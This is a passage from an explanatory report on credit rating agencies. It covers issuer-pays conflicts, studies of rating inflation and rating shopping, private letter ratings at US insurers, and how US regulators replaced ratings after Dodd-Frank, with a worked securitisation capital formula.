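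Messages like these prove that the pressure existed and sometimes worked, but they are a poor guide to how often, because the subcommittee picked them from millions of pages. In June 2007, for example, Merrill Lynch accepted a higher fee from Moody's on the understanding that the two would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The subcommittee's 2010 memo did not include Moody's reply, printed in the final report, that the outcome of the analysis should be independent of any discussion about fees. And the S&P director who complained about massaged numbers wrote a month later that bending the criteria to win a deal was "a bad idea", so at least some staff were arguing to protect the firm's reputation.

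The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission nevertheless concluded that issuer-pays had seriously undermined the quality of ratings. In February 2013 the US government sued S&P for fraud over its mortgage ratings from 2004 to 2007, according to White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*. Both S&P and Moody's settled with the government over inflated mortgage ratings, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid nearly $864 million in 2017. Neither settlement included a finding that the agency had broken the law.

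### Measuring the bias

Statistical work can give stronger evidence than emails if it can separate the effect of payment from ordinary error. The neatest attempt, Griffin and Tang's (2011) *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compares two departments of the same agency. One rated new CDOs and brought in the fees, while the other monitored the CDOs afterwards. The rating department's assumptions were more favourable. Neither changes in the pool between the two departments' reports nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the gap, and the CDOs with the most favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Under the monitoring department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test. Both departments belonged to the same company and had the same general knowledge of mortgages, so the difference is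 hard to attribute to ignorance.

A second study by the same economists, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), examined how analysts at a leading agency adjusted model results for 916 CDOs. It found that the agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied was safe. The agency added more when the model allowed less. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for an AA.

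The deals with large adjustments suffered worse downgrades than the others, which is evidence against an innocent explanation. If analysts had made the adjustments because they knew something good about these deals that the model left out, the deals should have held up about as well as the others.

Jiang and colleagues tested the conflict in a quieter market, using S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors to charging borrowers. Moody's already charged borrowers, so its rating of the same bond served as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, but they rose after the switch and the difference disappeared. They also found that S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, either because the expected fee was larger or because the bond was weaker.

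The comparison with Moody's is good evidence, because anything that affected all bonds in 1974 should have affected Moody's ratings too. The SEC's broker-dealer rule of June 1975 increased the demand for ratings, but it is not obvious why it would have changed S&P's ratings but not Moody's. The comparison does not show which level of ratings was correct. S&P could have been too strict before 1974, although that would not explain why its ratings rose only for the bonds with the strongest conflict.

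More recent comparisons use agencies that investors still pay. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sells its ratings to subscribers. Moody's changed its grades less often and was slower to spot borrowers heading for default. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, but it was still slower after Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for this. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking borrowers, as measured by the accuracy ratio, which is high when most defaults are among the lowest-rated companies. The two firms differ in more than who pays them, and a better method at Rapid Ratings could explain part of the gap.

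Some bond investors seem to know about the bias. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand a higher yield from a company when its issuer-paid rating is more favourable than an investor-paid one. Buyers of CDOs were less careful, since the differences Griffin and Tang found between the two departments did not show up in the yields. A capital rule does not correct for the bias. A bank that privately thought a rating was inflated could still use its risk weight, at least until the 2017 revision required the bank to check.

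Adding competitors doesn't obviously help. Becker and Milbourn (2010), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and predicted default less well. This is what one would expect from the reputation argument, because agencies protect their good name for the sake of future profits, and competition reduces those profits while giving dissatisfied clients somewhere else to go. The finding is less secure than the others, since Bae and colleagues reported in 2015 that it depends on how one accounts for differences between industries.

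### The case for issuer-pays

Companies also paid the agencies for their ratings, but company ratings suffered nothing like the 2007 collapse in structured finance. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 securitisation tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. Home equity loans or first mortgages backed the securities in 64% of all structured-finance downgrades. If payment by the rated party were enough to ruin a rating, the downgrades should have been spread much more evenly.

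Several things could explain the difference. Few of the thousands of companies that borrow matter much to an agency's income, while a small number of investment banks brought in securitisation deals month after month. Companies also publish accounts that outsiders can check, and agencies have decades of experience with company defaults. Most importantly, a company can't easily redesign itself to get a better rating, whereas a bank could adjust the tranches of a securitisation until the model produced the rating it wanted.

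Defenders also point out that ratings continued to rank risks correctly. By September 2007, 0.04% of the mortgage securities that S&P had originally rated AAA had defaulted, compared with 1.09% of those it had rated BBB. Correct ranking is some evidence that an agency can judge risk when the grades compare different borrowers, but it is much weaker evidence within a securitisation. There, the lower tranches take losses first, so the AAA tranche has to do at least as well as the BBB tranche even if the agency knows nothing about mortgages. For a capital rule to work, ratings must also get the level of risk right.

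A stronger argument is that investors who pay for ratings have conflicts of interest too. An investor who already owns a bond doesn't want an agency to downgrade it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. In October 2007, Moody's chief credit officer wrote that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends" because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades.

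History also gives the defence some support. Investors were paying the agencies in 1929, and the agencies still missed the crash. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business but argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make ratings accurate. An agency also needs a reason to spend money on getting them right. Returning to subscriptions would also mean that the public could no longer see most grades for free.

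### Conflict or bad models?

By February 2010 most of the AAA mortgage securities issued at the height of the boom had fallen to junk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the percentages by year of issue and type of loan, including these:

| Year of issue | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, fixed rate | Subprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 53% |
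| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 91% |

Banks paid for the ratings in all four years, and in 2004 S&P's staff were already worried about losing deals. Yet 89% of the subprime AAA securities from 2004 were still investment grade in 2010, compared with 7% of those from 2006. The pressure on the agencies may have grown in between, but the more obvious change was in the mortgages. Lending standards fell, and borrowers who bought near the 2006 peak in house prices soon owed more than their homes were worth. Securities backed by prime loans collapsed too.

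The models were poorly suited to this. Much of their subprime data came from the years since the mid-1990s, when house prices were rising, and many of the newer types of loan had hardly any history. The models also underestimated how often loans would default together. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche loses money only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the loans always default together, it is 10%. The former head of S&P's CDO group told the subcommittee that the model had set the correlation for mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, and that 80 or 90 would have been more accurate. CDO models then took the ratings of the underlying mortgage securities as given, so any mistake in those ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

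Some of the firms that paid for these ratings evidently believed them, or at least did not know how wrong they were. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that, as of October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion on CDOs of this kind. Banks may have held some of the securities only because they couldn't sell them in time, but a bank that knew its AAA tranches were nearly worthless would have tried hard not to hold so many.

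The bias that Griffin and Tang measured is also too small to explain why securities rated AAA ended up as junk. If most AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's AA standard, an honest agency using the same model would have rated them AA. Under the Basel II table, AA and AAA tranches had the same 20% risk weight, so the correction would not have raised a bank's capital requirement.

But bad incentives can contribute to bad models, because an agency can have good commercial reasons not to improve a model it honestly believes. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while its revenue soared. The former head of mortgage ratings at S&P said management would not pay for a better model because the group often had 92% of the market already and accuracy would not bring in more money. Clients were not asking for stricter ratings either.

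In July 2006, S&P updated its mortgage model and concluded that new subprime securities needed 40% more protection against losses. Despite knowing this, it did not retest the ones it had already rated. Moody's had a similar policy of not re-evaluating every affected rating when its methods changed. Both agencies were short of monitoring staff, which explains part of the delay, but retesting would also have meant many downgrades that banks and investors did not want.

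Nobody has reliably measured how much the conflict contributed to the ratings' failure. The evidence suggests that it modestly raised many ratings, discouraged the agencies from improving their models, and kept old ratings in place after the agencies had reason to doubt them. The models and data probably contributed more than the conflict did to the mass downgrades from AAA to junk. An agency paid by investors might have noticed the trouble earlier and would probably have given fewer AAA ratings, but with the same house-price data it would still have misrated a great many mortgage securities.

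## Rating shopping and the value a rule gives to a grade

Published ratings could still be too high even if every rating agency were honest and ignored fees, because an issuer can collect several opinions and publish only the best. A capital rule that rewards high grades can also weaken an agency's reason to be accurate, because it makes a high grade worth paying for even when nobody believes it.

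### The best of three honest grades

Suppose a company deserves a BBB+ and three agencies rate it. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the scale, such as from BBB+ to A-). If the company picks one agency in advance and publishes whatever grade that agency gives, the grade is right on average but at least one notch too high about 16% of the time.

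Now suppose the company sees all three grades and publishes the best one. Each grade has an 84.1% chance of being lower than one notch above the correct grade, so the chance that all three are is 0.841 × 0.841 × 0.841, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that the published grade is at least one notch too high. On average it is about 0.85 notches too high, although no agency is biased.

| Agencies consulted | Average error of the best grade | Chance it is at least one notch too high |
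|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 notches | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 notches | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 notches | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 notches | 82% |

Under the Basel II table, one notch is enough to move this company from a risk weight of 100% to 50%. By shopping among three agencies, the company raises the chance that a bank can lend it $100 million with $4 million of capital instead of $8 million from 16% to 40%. (An AI developer that published the lowest of three capability scores would produce the same bias in the other direction.)

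Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a model of the ratings market around this effect. In the model, agencies report honestly, and the issuer sees the ratings before deciding which to disclose. With a simple asset the agencies mostly agree, so a second opinion is rarely worth buying. With a complex asset they disagree more, and the best grade is further from the truth. In the example above, the best of three grades is on average only 0.2 notches too high if the standard deviation is a quarter of a notch, but 1.7 notches too high if it is two notches.

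This may partly explain why company ratings held up so much better than ratings of mortgage securities, since the agencies presumably disagreed less about ordinary companies. The theory also implies that an issuer may prefer a complicated security to a simple one, because the issuer benefits when the agencies disagree.

The numbers in the table probably overstate the bias, because real agencies use similar data and methods and tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the bias from picking the best of three falls by half, to 0.42 notches. But then all three are more likely to be wrong together, as they were in 2007, and the company can get an inflated rating without shopping.

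Investors usually don't know how many agencies a company consulted, so they can't tell when to mark down a grade because it was the best of three. Brian Clarkson, then the president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market could not tell which agencies had seen a deal without being hired. A capital rule has the same problem, since Basel's method for combining several ratings ignores any that the issuer left unpublished.

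### Why another agency can make things worse

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) compared markets with one and two rating agencies and found that the second agency often does harm, even though more competition is the usual remedy for a bad product.

In their model, an investment is either good and never defaults, or bad and sometimes does. An agency gets an imperfect signal of which type it is. It shows the issuer a proposed grade, and the issuer pays only if it wants that grade published. Some investors are sophisticated and take the agency's incentives into account. Others are "trusting" and take a grade at face value. Trusting investors might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on the investment's performance, or managers whose rules require them to buy whatever has a good rating.

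Suppose each agency receives a signal that is right 80% of the time and always reports it truthfully. A single agency gives a bad investment a good grade 20% of the time. With two independent agencies, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%. If the two grades differ, the issuer publishes the good one, hides the bad one and charges trusting investors a high price. Sophisticated investors can guess why the second grade is missing and don't buy at that price. The market as a whole does worse with two honest agencies than with one, even though two have more information.

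Competition has one benefit in the model. A second good grade adds less to the price than the first, so an agency with a rival can charge less for a good grade and gains less by lying. Two agencies that tell the truth are better than one that lies. But this outcome is possible only if there are few trusting investors, and it disappears in a version of the model with two periods, where the penalty for lying is the loss of future fees. Competition then reduces the penalty as much as it reduces the gain from lying, so one agency lies under the same conditions as two, and having one is always better.

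These results depend on there being enough trusting investors to make shopping profitable, and on the issuer's right to suppress a grade. If the issuer has to buy both ratings regardless of the grades, Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies do better than one, because the agencies have no reason to inflate and investors see both ratings. Paying the agency before it gives its opinion would remove its reason to inflate but would not stop shopping, so the issuer would also have to disclose every rating it sought. Even that might not be enough, because an issuer that can predict which agency will be most generous can approach only that one.

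### A grade as a licence

The law professor Frank Partnoy went further in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), arguing that a rating's main value comes from the rules that refer to it. He called this value a regulatory licence. A high rating lets a company sell bonds to investors who otherwise could not buy them, or would have to hold more capital to do so. The company will pay for this access even if the rating contains no new information.

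Partnoy explained the idea with an imaginary meat-grading company called Upton Sinclair, Inc. At first buyers use its grades only because they find them accurate, and if the company starts approving bad meat, they stop paying for its opinion. Then the government rules that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved grader. The few approved graders can now raise their prices and approve meat full of fat and filler, because buyers need the seal anyway. The company must now protect its standing with the regulator rather than with buyers, and the regulator probably knows less about the meat than they do.

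Mercury Finance was an American lender whose short-term debt was popular with money market funds. Federal rules generally let such a fund put no more than 1% of its assets into any one company's "second tier" debt. Moody's and S&P rated Mercury's debt second tier, but two smaller agencies, Thomson BankWatch and Duff & Phelps, rated it first tier, which was enough to satisfy the rule. Three funds run by Strong Capital Management therefore complied while holding about 5% of their assets in Mercury's debt. At the end of January 1997, Mercury failed to repay $17 million. The smaller agencies' ratings may have been honest, but the rule gave them as much weight as the ratings from Moody's and S&P, which turned out to be right.

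The theory explains why issuers care so much about the investment-grade line. In 1997 more than half of the new capital trusts that insurers asked Moody's and S&P to rate got the lowest investment-grade rating. If a rating mattered only for its information, issuers would have no special reason to aim for that grade.

Partnoy went further and claimed that ratings had little informational value. One of his main pieces of evidence was that the extra yield on bonds with a given rating changes a lot over time. This is weak evidence, because a recession can raise yields on every grade while the ranking stays useful. The timing of the agencies' growth is also ambiguous. They became more important after regulators adopted ratings in the 1930s and 1970s, but large defaults in both periods also gave investors new reasons to worry about credit.

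Even an informative rating can cause trouble if it also serves as a licence. Partnoy (2009), in *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, told the SEC that the agencies' incompetence and conflicts were symptoms of a deeper problem, the dependence on ratings in law and private contracts. On this view, changing who pays the agency would not help much. Private grading is not itself the problem. Insurance companies set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test appliances, and by the 1920s consumers trusted its labels although no law supported them.

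### When the buyer also wants a high grade

The argument that reputation keeps agencies honest assumes that investors want accurate ratings. A capital rule can change what they want.

Suppose a bank is considering buying a $100 million tranche that it privately believes deserves a BBB. Under Basel II the bank needs $8 million of capital if the tranche is rated BBB and $1.6 million if it is rated AAA. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and deposits cost the bank 3%, replacing $6.4 million of shareholders' money with deposits saves $448,000 a year. The bank can share the saving with the issuer by accepting a slightly lower yield. Both then gain from the wrong rating, though neither has been deceived. The depositors, or the government that insures them, bear the extra risk.

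*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency that chooses how much effort to spend on finding out which borrowers are good. Investors understand the agency's incentives, so it can't profit by fooling them. In the model, a rule that favours highly rated securities always increases their number. A small regulatory benefit may make ratings more or less informative, but if the benefit is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and gives out high ratings for the sake of that benefit.

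A simplified example shows why there is a threshold. An agency has 100 clients, 50 of them good, and can find out which ones are good for $10 million in total. If it does, its high grade is believable and worth $1 million to each good client. The rule adds an amount, R, to the value of any high grade, and the agency can charge clients the grade's full value.

Let R be the amount, in millions of dollars, that each client pays for the regulatory benefit of a high grade. If the agency does the research and gives only the good clients a high grade, its profit in millions is 50 × (1 + R) − 10, or 40 + 50R. If it skips the research and gives everyone a high grade, investors learn nothing, but all 100 clients still pay for the regulatory benefit, and the agency earns 100R. When R is $0.5 million, the agency earns $65 million with research and $50 million without it. When R is $1 million, it earns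 $90 million with research and $100 million without it. The agency stops doing research once R passes $0.8 million.

The regulator has made the ratings uninformative by relying on them too heavily. They might have been informative if less had depended on them, so the agency's record before the rule is a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards. Real agencies haven't graded everyone AAA, partly because they could lose their recognition or face lawsuits. But when a regulator gives banks a strong incentive to hold safe assets, it also creates a strong incentive to relabel risky ones as safe.

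### What the tests found

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for rating shopping among CDOs backed by other asset-backed securities. They reasoned that an issuer who collected several opinions and discarded the bad ones would often end up with a single rating for the tranche. They therefore tested whether the number of agencies rating a tranche, from none to three, predicted later downgrades. Tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded within a year of issue, and their downgrades were more severe, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the work.

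The authors called their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because an issuer may also settle for one rating when a deal is small or unusual, and such deals might do worse anyway. The effect was strongest for tranches rated only by S&P. Issuers may have taken their worst deals to S&P because it was the most lenient, or S&P may have had a worse model for those deals.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Simple shopping predicts the opposite, since a second AAA should be some reassurance. They also found that an agency tended to adjust its results upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If agencies match the most generous competitor, the issuer can publish every grade and all of them will be too high. Counting ratings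 would then not reveal the effect of competition, and a rule that required two ratings would give less protection than it seems to.

Evidence for the regulatory licence is stronger, because rules sometimes change while ratings stay the same. The best test is in Kisgen and Strahan's *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), which studies the SEC's decision in February 2003 to recognise a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), as an NRSRO. DBRS had already rated many American companies and investors could see those ratings, so the decision changed only their legal effect.

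Yields then moved towards the level the DBRS ratings implied. For each notch by which DBRS rated a company above the other agencies, its borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond. The effect was larger near the investment-grade line. It came mostly from companies that DBRS rated more favourably than the others did. This helps to rule out the explanation that the SEC's approval merely convinced investors of DBRS's competence, since its unfavourable ratings should then have moved yields too. The study rests on a single decision about a fairly small agency.

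Company bonds provide more evidence that rules give a grade value than that issuers shop for grades. When three agencies rate a bond, many rules and investment mandates use the middle rating. If Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, Fitch's rating determines which side it falls on. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, found that a third rating mattered mainly in these cases. It added little information about the chance of default, and their tests did not support the idea that companies bought it to shop for a better grade. That is consistent with Skreta and Veldkamp's prediction that shopping is less of a problem for simple assets.

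Stanton and Wallace (2018) studied a sudden increase in the reward for a high rating in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*. Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) are backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property. In 2002 American regulators cut the risk weight on CMBS rated AA or AAA from 100% to 20%, but gave no comparable relief to lower-rated CMBS.

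After the change, yields on AA and AAA CMBS fell relative to yields on company bonds, while those on lower-rated CMBS did not. Buyers were evidently willing to pay for the capital relief. Agencies upgraded lower-rated CMBS to AA or AAA faster than they upgraded comparable residential mortgage securities, and they let the layer of lower tranches protecting AAA investors shrink until it was too thin for the risk.

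Residential lending standards collapsed before 2008, which makes it hard to separate the effects of bad ratings from those of bad loans. Stanton and Wallace found no comparable deterioration in commercial loans, so it is harder to blame the inflated CMBS ratings on a surge of unfamiliar mortgages. But the protective layer had been thinning since the 1990s, so the 2002 rule can't have started the thinning, though it gave banks a good reason to welcome it.

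### Private credit and American insurers

Congress ordered only federal regulators to stop using ratings. US states regulate insurers, and their capital rules still use ratings, which has led to a new dispute about rating shopping.

Private credit consists mainly of loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to companies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, estimated the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Life insurers are large buyers. Many of the loans have no public rating, so the insurer relies on a private letter rating, which only the issuer and selected investors can see. The German agency Scope Ratings (2026) sent a collection of articles on the subject, mostly from the *Financial Times*, to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the European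 Union. As a rating agency, Scope has an interest in the outcome, but the articles include replies from the agencies under criticism.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, sorts insurers' investments into six main categories, the first two of which are investment grade. A loan with no rating falls into the sixth, which requires a great deal of capital. An insurer can pay the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office to assess the loan, or it can use a rating from an approved agency. The NAIC must treat AAA ratings from all approved agencies as equal.

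Between 2019 and 2023 the number of privately rated securities that American insurers held rose from 2,850 to 8,152. By 2023 smaller agencies such as Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS, the successor to Dominion, rated 86% of them. In 2024 the NAIC reported that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than its own office's assessments. The gap was 3 notches for the smaller agencies and 1.9 for the large ones. In 2023 insurers replaced the office's assessment with a private rating for 109 securities, of which 80% moved up and 4% moved down.

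Honest raters could produce part of the pattern in these figures. An insurer will pay for another opinion only if it thinks the office has been too harsh. Suppose the office and one agency both make independent errors of one notch, and the insurer switches only when the agency's grade is higher. The average gap will be about 1.1 notches. For the gap to reach 2.74 notches this way, the errors would have to be about 2.4 notches, or insurers would have to consult several agencies. Otherwise the agencies' standards must be more lenient than the office's. We can't tell from the comparison which of them is right, but a disagreement this large matters a lot for a capital rule.

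Fitch and KBRA quarrelled publicly over the study in May 2025. The NAIC had just taken it off its website, saying it needed editorial work "to clarify the analysis presented". Fitch then used it in a report criticising KBRA and other agencies. KBRA called the study "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of misleading the market to win business in private credit. Fitch stood by its report and pointed out that earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions. By late October the NAIC had still not published a corrected version. Fitch was the largest provider of private letter ratings among the big three agencies, so both firms were defending a commercial interest.

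Egan-Jones has attracted the most criticism. It had about 20 analysts and issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024, roughly 180 per analyst. In January 2026 Bermuda's financial regulator removed it from its list of recognised agencies. In March the SEC, considering the agency's application to rate two more classes of debt, questioned whether it could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Egan-Jones answered that this did not affect its existing licences. It said that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new deal, excluding simpler work such as monitoring, and that far fewer of its privately rated borrowers have defaulted than its ratings would predict. It also said that for 1,170 issuers that another major agency rated publicly, the average difference between the two agencies' ratings was only 0.19 notches.

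The comparison of public ratings is a fair point against the claim that Egan-Jones is generous everywhere, but anyone can check a public rating, and the dispute is about ratings that most people can't see. Low defaults are also some evidence in its favour, but weaker than they sound, because private credit has grown quickly and, as the FSB noted in May 2026, has not been through a prolonged downturn. AAA mortgage securities also had very few defaults until 2007.

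Egan-Jones also argued that its independence is secure because investors, rather than issuers, pay for most of its ratings. This would be a good answer to the usual complaint about the issuer-pays model, but it doesn't help much here because an insurer that pays for a rating may want a high grade as much as the borrower does.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which advises central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies might face commercial pressure to inflate private ratings. In 2024, insurers linked to private equity groups relied on such ratings for about a quarter of their investments. Absolute Strategy Research, a consultancy, estimated that American life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion of capital if private ratings matched the NAIC's assessments. Marc Rowan, the head of the investment firm Apollo, denied that private ratings were a looming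 danger to the financial system and praised KBRA and DBRS for their expertise. He added that Apollo's own insurer did not use Egan-Jones.

Supervisors have moved towards checking private ratings rather than banning them. Since January 2026, the NAIC's office has been able to challenge a rating that differs from its own view by at least three notches. A Bank of England official said in April 2026 that insurers may use private ratings to inform their internal ratings but not to replace them. European law on rating agencies doesn't cover private ratings. ESMA asked for evidence by the end of May 2026 on their benefits compared with public ratings, and on whether their secrecy weakens investors' own checks.

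KBRA said it would welcome full regulation of its private ratings, which it produces by the same procedures as its public ones, and several people in the industry told the *Financial Times* that the agencies would happily publish such ratings. Some lenders are less keen, and one in Britain told the financial news service 9fin that it would rather let some of its loans go unrated. Publication would let outsiders compare a rating with what later happened to the loan, but it would not reveal the lower grades that other agencies had offered before the borrower or insurer made its choice.

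## What the United States put in place of ratings

In July 2010 Congress tried to take away the regulatory licence that federal rules had given to credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed after the financial crisis, gave every federal agency a year to review its rules that required someone to judge a security's creditworthiness and find any references to credit ratings in them. Each agency then had to replace those references with another standard. Congress wanted the new standards to be as uniform as feasible but left their content to the agencies.

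Banks can still consult ratings, pension funds can still promise to hold only AAA bonds, and state insurance regulators can still base capital requirements on ratings. If Partnoy was right that ratings owe most of their value to regulation, the ban should have hurt the rating agencies badly. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominate the market, but this is only weak evidence against him, because many foreign regulators, American states and private contracts still require ratings.

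### What the regulators had to remove

The Federal Reserve told Congress in its *Report on Credit Ratings* that it had found 46 references to ratings in its own rules. Most were in its capital requirements, where a securitisation tranche rated AAA or AA had a risk weight of 20% and one rated BB had 200%. Others were more obscure. For example, the Fed limits what a bank may buy from its affiliates, but it exempted municipal bonds bought from an affiliated securities firm if they had any rating, however low.

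Ratings also determined how much a guarantee reduced a bank's capital requirement. A bank needed little capital against a security if an AAA-rated insurer had promised to cover the losses, so an insurer could in effect sell the use of its rating. By the end of 2007, the insurance group AIG had sold financial institutions $379 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, to give them "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". Soroushian recounts that the government rescued AIG before the agencies could cut its rating to junk.

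Federal and state regulators found several substitutes for ratings:

| Who assesses the risk now | Where the assessment counts |
|---|---|
| The bank or fund itself, using a written definition | Which securities it may own, and which guarantees and collateral reduce its capital requirement |
| The regulator, through a formula | Bank capital for securitisations |
| The OECD, through its country risk scores | Bank capital for lending to governments and foreign banks |
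| Firms that state regulators hire | Insurers' capital for mortgage securities |

### Asking the bank to judge

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which first put ratings into bank rules in 1931, took them out of its rules on bond purchases in 2012. The old definition of investment grade covered bonds that an agency put in one of the top four rating categories. The new definition, which the OCC explains in *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2012), requires the bank to determine that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full and timely repayment. The bank may use ratings in its analysis or ignore them, but it may not rely on them alone.

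The SEC made a similar change for money market funds in 2015. A fund's board must now decide whether short-term debt presents minimal credit risk. The Strong funds could buy large amounts of Mercury Finance's debt under the old rule because two small agencies had given it a first-tier rating. The new rule would have required their board to form and defend its own view of the company.

This approach gets rid of the licence, since no agency's grade determines whether a bank may own a bond. It also makes forced selling less likely. If an agency cuts a bond from BBB- to BB+, a bank that still expects full repayment can keep it. But the bank is judging a bond it already owns or wants to own, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an issuer that grades itself. The supervisor can reject the bank's conclusion, but only if it notices the problem.

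A written definition is also too imprecise for setting risk weights. It can work for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bank may buy a certain bond, but the Basel II table for companies had four weights. The regulator of credit unions tried to distinguish two levels of quality with the phrases "adequate capacity" and "very strong capacity" to repay, but it is hard to see how two lenders would reliably agree on which borrowers met each standard. David Wilson, then the OCC's chief national bank examiner, told Congress in 2011 that it was hard to write definitions precise enough to sort loans into Basel's categories.

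### A formula for securitisations

For securitisations, the federal banking regulators wrote a formula called the simplified supervisory formula approach. It ignores opinions about the tranche and uses facts about the loans and the order in which the tranches take losses. It has five inputs:

- **A**, the attachment point, is the share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche loses anything.
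- **D**, the detachment point, is the share of the pool that must be lost to wipe the tranche out.
- **K_G** is the average capital requirement for the underlying loans, as a fraction of their value. For company loans with a risk weight of 100%, it is 0.08.
- **W** is the fraction of the loans that are at least 90 days overdue or in similar trouble.
- **p** is a surcharge for the extra risks of securitisation, including the danger that the loans default together. It is 0.5 for an ordinary securitisation.

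The bank first raises the pool's capital requirement to reflect bad loans:

K_A = (1 − W) × K_G + 0.5 × W

It then calculates three intermediate values:

a = −1 ÷ (p × K_A)

u = D − K_A

l = A − K_A, or 0 if that is negative

Finally, with e as the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), it calculates:

K = (e^(a × u) − e^(a × l)) ÷ (a × (u − l))

risk weight = K × 1,250%

Multiplying 1,250% by the 8% minimum gives 100%, so K is the fraction of the holding that the bank must fund with capital. Any part of a tranche below K_A gets a weight of 1,250%, because it absorbs the losses that the capital on the loans was supposed to cover. The formula applies to the part above K_A, and a tranche that spans K_A gets a weighted average. No tranche can have a weight below 20%.

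For example, a bank might hold $100 million of a tranche that covers losses from 8% to 12% on a pool of company loans with no overdue payments. K_G is 0.08 and W is zero, so K_A is also 0.08. Then a is −1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.08) = −25, u is 0.04 and l is 0. The top of the fraction is e^(−1) − 1, or −0.632, and the bottom is −25 × 0.04, or −1. K is therefore 0.632 and the risk weight is 790%, so the bank needs $63.2 million of capital.

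The same pool gives these results for other tranches:

| Losses the tranche covers | Risk weight | Capital for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 8% | 1,250% | $100 million |
| 8% to 12% | 790% | $63.2 million |
| 12% to 16% | 291% | $23.3 million |
| 16% to 20% | 107% | $8.6 million |
| 20% to 100% | 20% (the minimum) | $1.6 million |

Without the 20% minimum, a bank that held every tranche would need about 50% more capital than one that held the loans directly, because p is 0.5. For $1 billion of loans, that means $120 million instead of $80 million. The minimum raises the total to about $131 million.

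The formula has no boundaries between grades, so a small change in a tranche has a small effect. If the tranche covers losses from 8.5% to 12.5% instead, the capital requirement falls from $63.2 million to $55.8 million. The arranger also can't shop among competing assessors, because the regulators supply the method. Smaller banks with little trading may use a simpler alternative called the gross-up approach, but Soroushian notes that a bank must use the same approach for all its securitisations. A bank that lacks the data for either approach must apply a weight of 1,250%, which gives arrangers a strong reason to disclose the condition of the loans.

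But the formula uses very little information about the loans. Every company has the same risk weight, so a pool of loans to the soundest companies in the country and a pool of loans to companies near bankruptcy both have a K_G of 0.08 and get identical results until borrowers fall behind. An arranger who wants a high yield for a given capital requirement should therefore choose the weaker companies. Soroushian suggested adding local unemployment and house prices, which might predict missed payments.

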